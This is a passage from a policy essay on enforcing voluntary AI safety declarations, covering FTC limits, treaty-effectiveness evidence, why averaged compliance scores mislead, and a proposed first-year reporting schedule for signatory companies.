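Enforcement also depends on officials. Customers cannot sue under section 5, though many states have similar laws that allow it. The FTC is among the regulators now investigating harms from AI, according to Crowell & Moring. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created to help keep the United States ahead in AI. That role may make him less willing to penalize a company for moving too fast.

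Lawyers who want to limit this risk before a company signs will ask for "aims to" instead of "will", and general principles instead of numbers, because courts tend to consider such language too vague to mislead anyone. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage reporting. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike could face a false-advertising claim over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then held back its next corporate responsibility report, settled the case in 2003 for $1.5 million, and resumed reporting in 2005.

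Drafters can limit this by keeping the firm promises few and narrow, and by giving companies, say, 30 days to correct a mistake publicly before they can be suspended. Such a clause would not bind the FTC, but the agency has less reason to pursue a company that corrects its own errors promptly.

### What a review of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties work and analysed the 82 better ones in more detail. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Among the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make these other treaties more effective. When treaties did work, they seemed to do so through social pressure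 and changing norms rather than slower legal processes.

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, which could make enforcement look more useful than it is. The review does not show that reporting is useless, because nobody can enforce a promise without evidence that someone has broken it.

If binding treaties without enforcement usually disappoint, there is little reason to expect more from a non-binding AI declaration without it. A convener cannot raise tariffs on a company, but customers can refuse to buy from it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate users count good Hiroshima reports in a company's favour when they award contracts. A health service that bought only from signatories in good standing would come closer to enforcement than anything a secretariat could do alone.

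The finding on social pressure is more encouraging, because embarrassment can work without a binding text. But it may work less well on technology executives, who may change jobs before the second annual report, than on governments, which meet at summits for decades.

### Why a single average misleads

Suppose a declaration contains eight commitments. Seven are easy to keep, such as publishing a contact address for safety researchers, and the eighth is to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Company A keeps the first seven and ignores the eighth. Company B waits the 60 days but breaks two of the easy ones.

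| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy commitments kept | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Commitment on pace | Ignored | Kept |
| Plain average | 87.5% | 75% |
| Verdict with pace reported separately | Broke the main promise | Kept the main promise, with two lesser failures |

A newspaper that prints the averages will put Company A first, although it did nothing about the race. Longer declarations make this worse. With 19 easy commitments and one on pace, Company A would score 95 per cent, so a company that dislikes one clause has a reason to propose many harmless ones.

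Giving the commitment on pace half the weight would lower Company A to 50 per cent and raise Company B to about 86. But people will argue about why it should be half, and points for easier commitments can still make up for some of the failure on pace. Britain's driving test uses a better rule. A learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one, however well the rest of the drive went.

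The organisers of a declaration could mark two or three commitments as critical and report each one separately. A company that broke one could not be listed as compliant, however high its average score. The organisers would have to choose the critical commitments before the launch, or the scorer could pick them later to embarrass a particular company. They should also separate "broken" from "no evidence", which Wang and colleagues scored alike in their rubric for the White House commitments. A company that provided no evidence on a critical commitment would still not count as compliant, but readers would know that nobody had found it breaking that commitment.

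### A first-year schedule

This schedule is for a declaration launched in mid-January 2027. It produces results before the G20 summit in Manchester that November.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What a delay would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The convener raises three years' money, appoints the head of the secretariat and agrees the critical commitments with the signatories | The launch mattered more than the follow-up |
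| 15 January | The secretariat publishes the text, the reporting form, and the name of the officer who signed for each company | Some companies have not really signed |
| 28 February | Each signatory publishes what it was already doing on the day it signed | Nobody will be able to measure the pledge's effect |
| 1 April | The complaints route opens to employees, customers and the public | The signatories disagree about who may accuse them |
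| 30 June | First reports are due, with evidence for each critical commitment | Companies had no system for collecting the evidence |
| 14 July | The secretariat names every signatory that has not reported | The secretariat is afraid of its members |
| 15 September | Outside scorers send draft results to the companies, which have three weeks to correct facts | The scorers lack money or access |
| 15 October | The scorers publish the results, and the secretariat suspends companies that broke a critical commitment or never reported | A famous signatory did badly |
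| Early November | Signatories answer questions in public, as governments did at the Helsinki follow-up meetings, and propose revisions | Executives would rather not be asked |
| 15 December | The secretariat publishes version two, and each company signs it or leaves with a written reason | The signatories want to weaken a clause but not to be seen doing it |

A company that wants to leave during the year would give three months' notice and report on its time as a member. Without this rule, it could resign on 29 June and never publish a report.

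If money runs short, the organisers could postpone the complaints route and the new version by a year. They should keep the statements due in February despite any cuts, because these take each company only a few days' work and nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.
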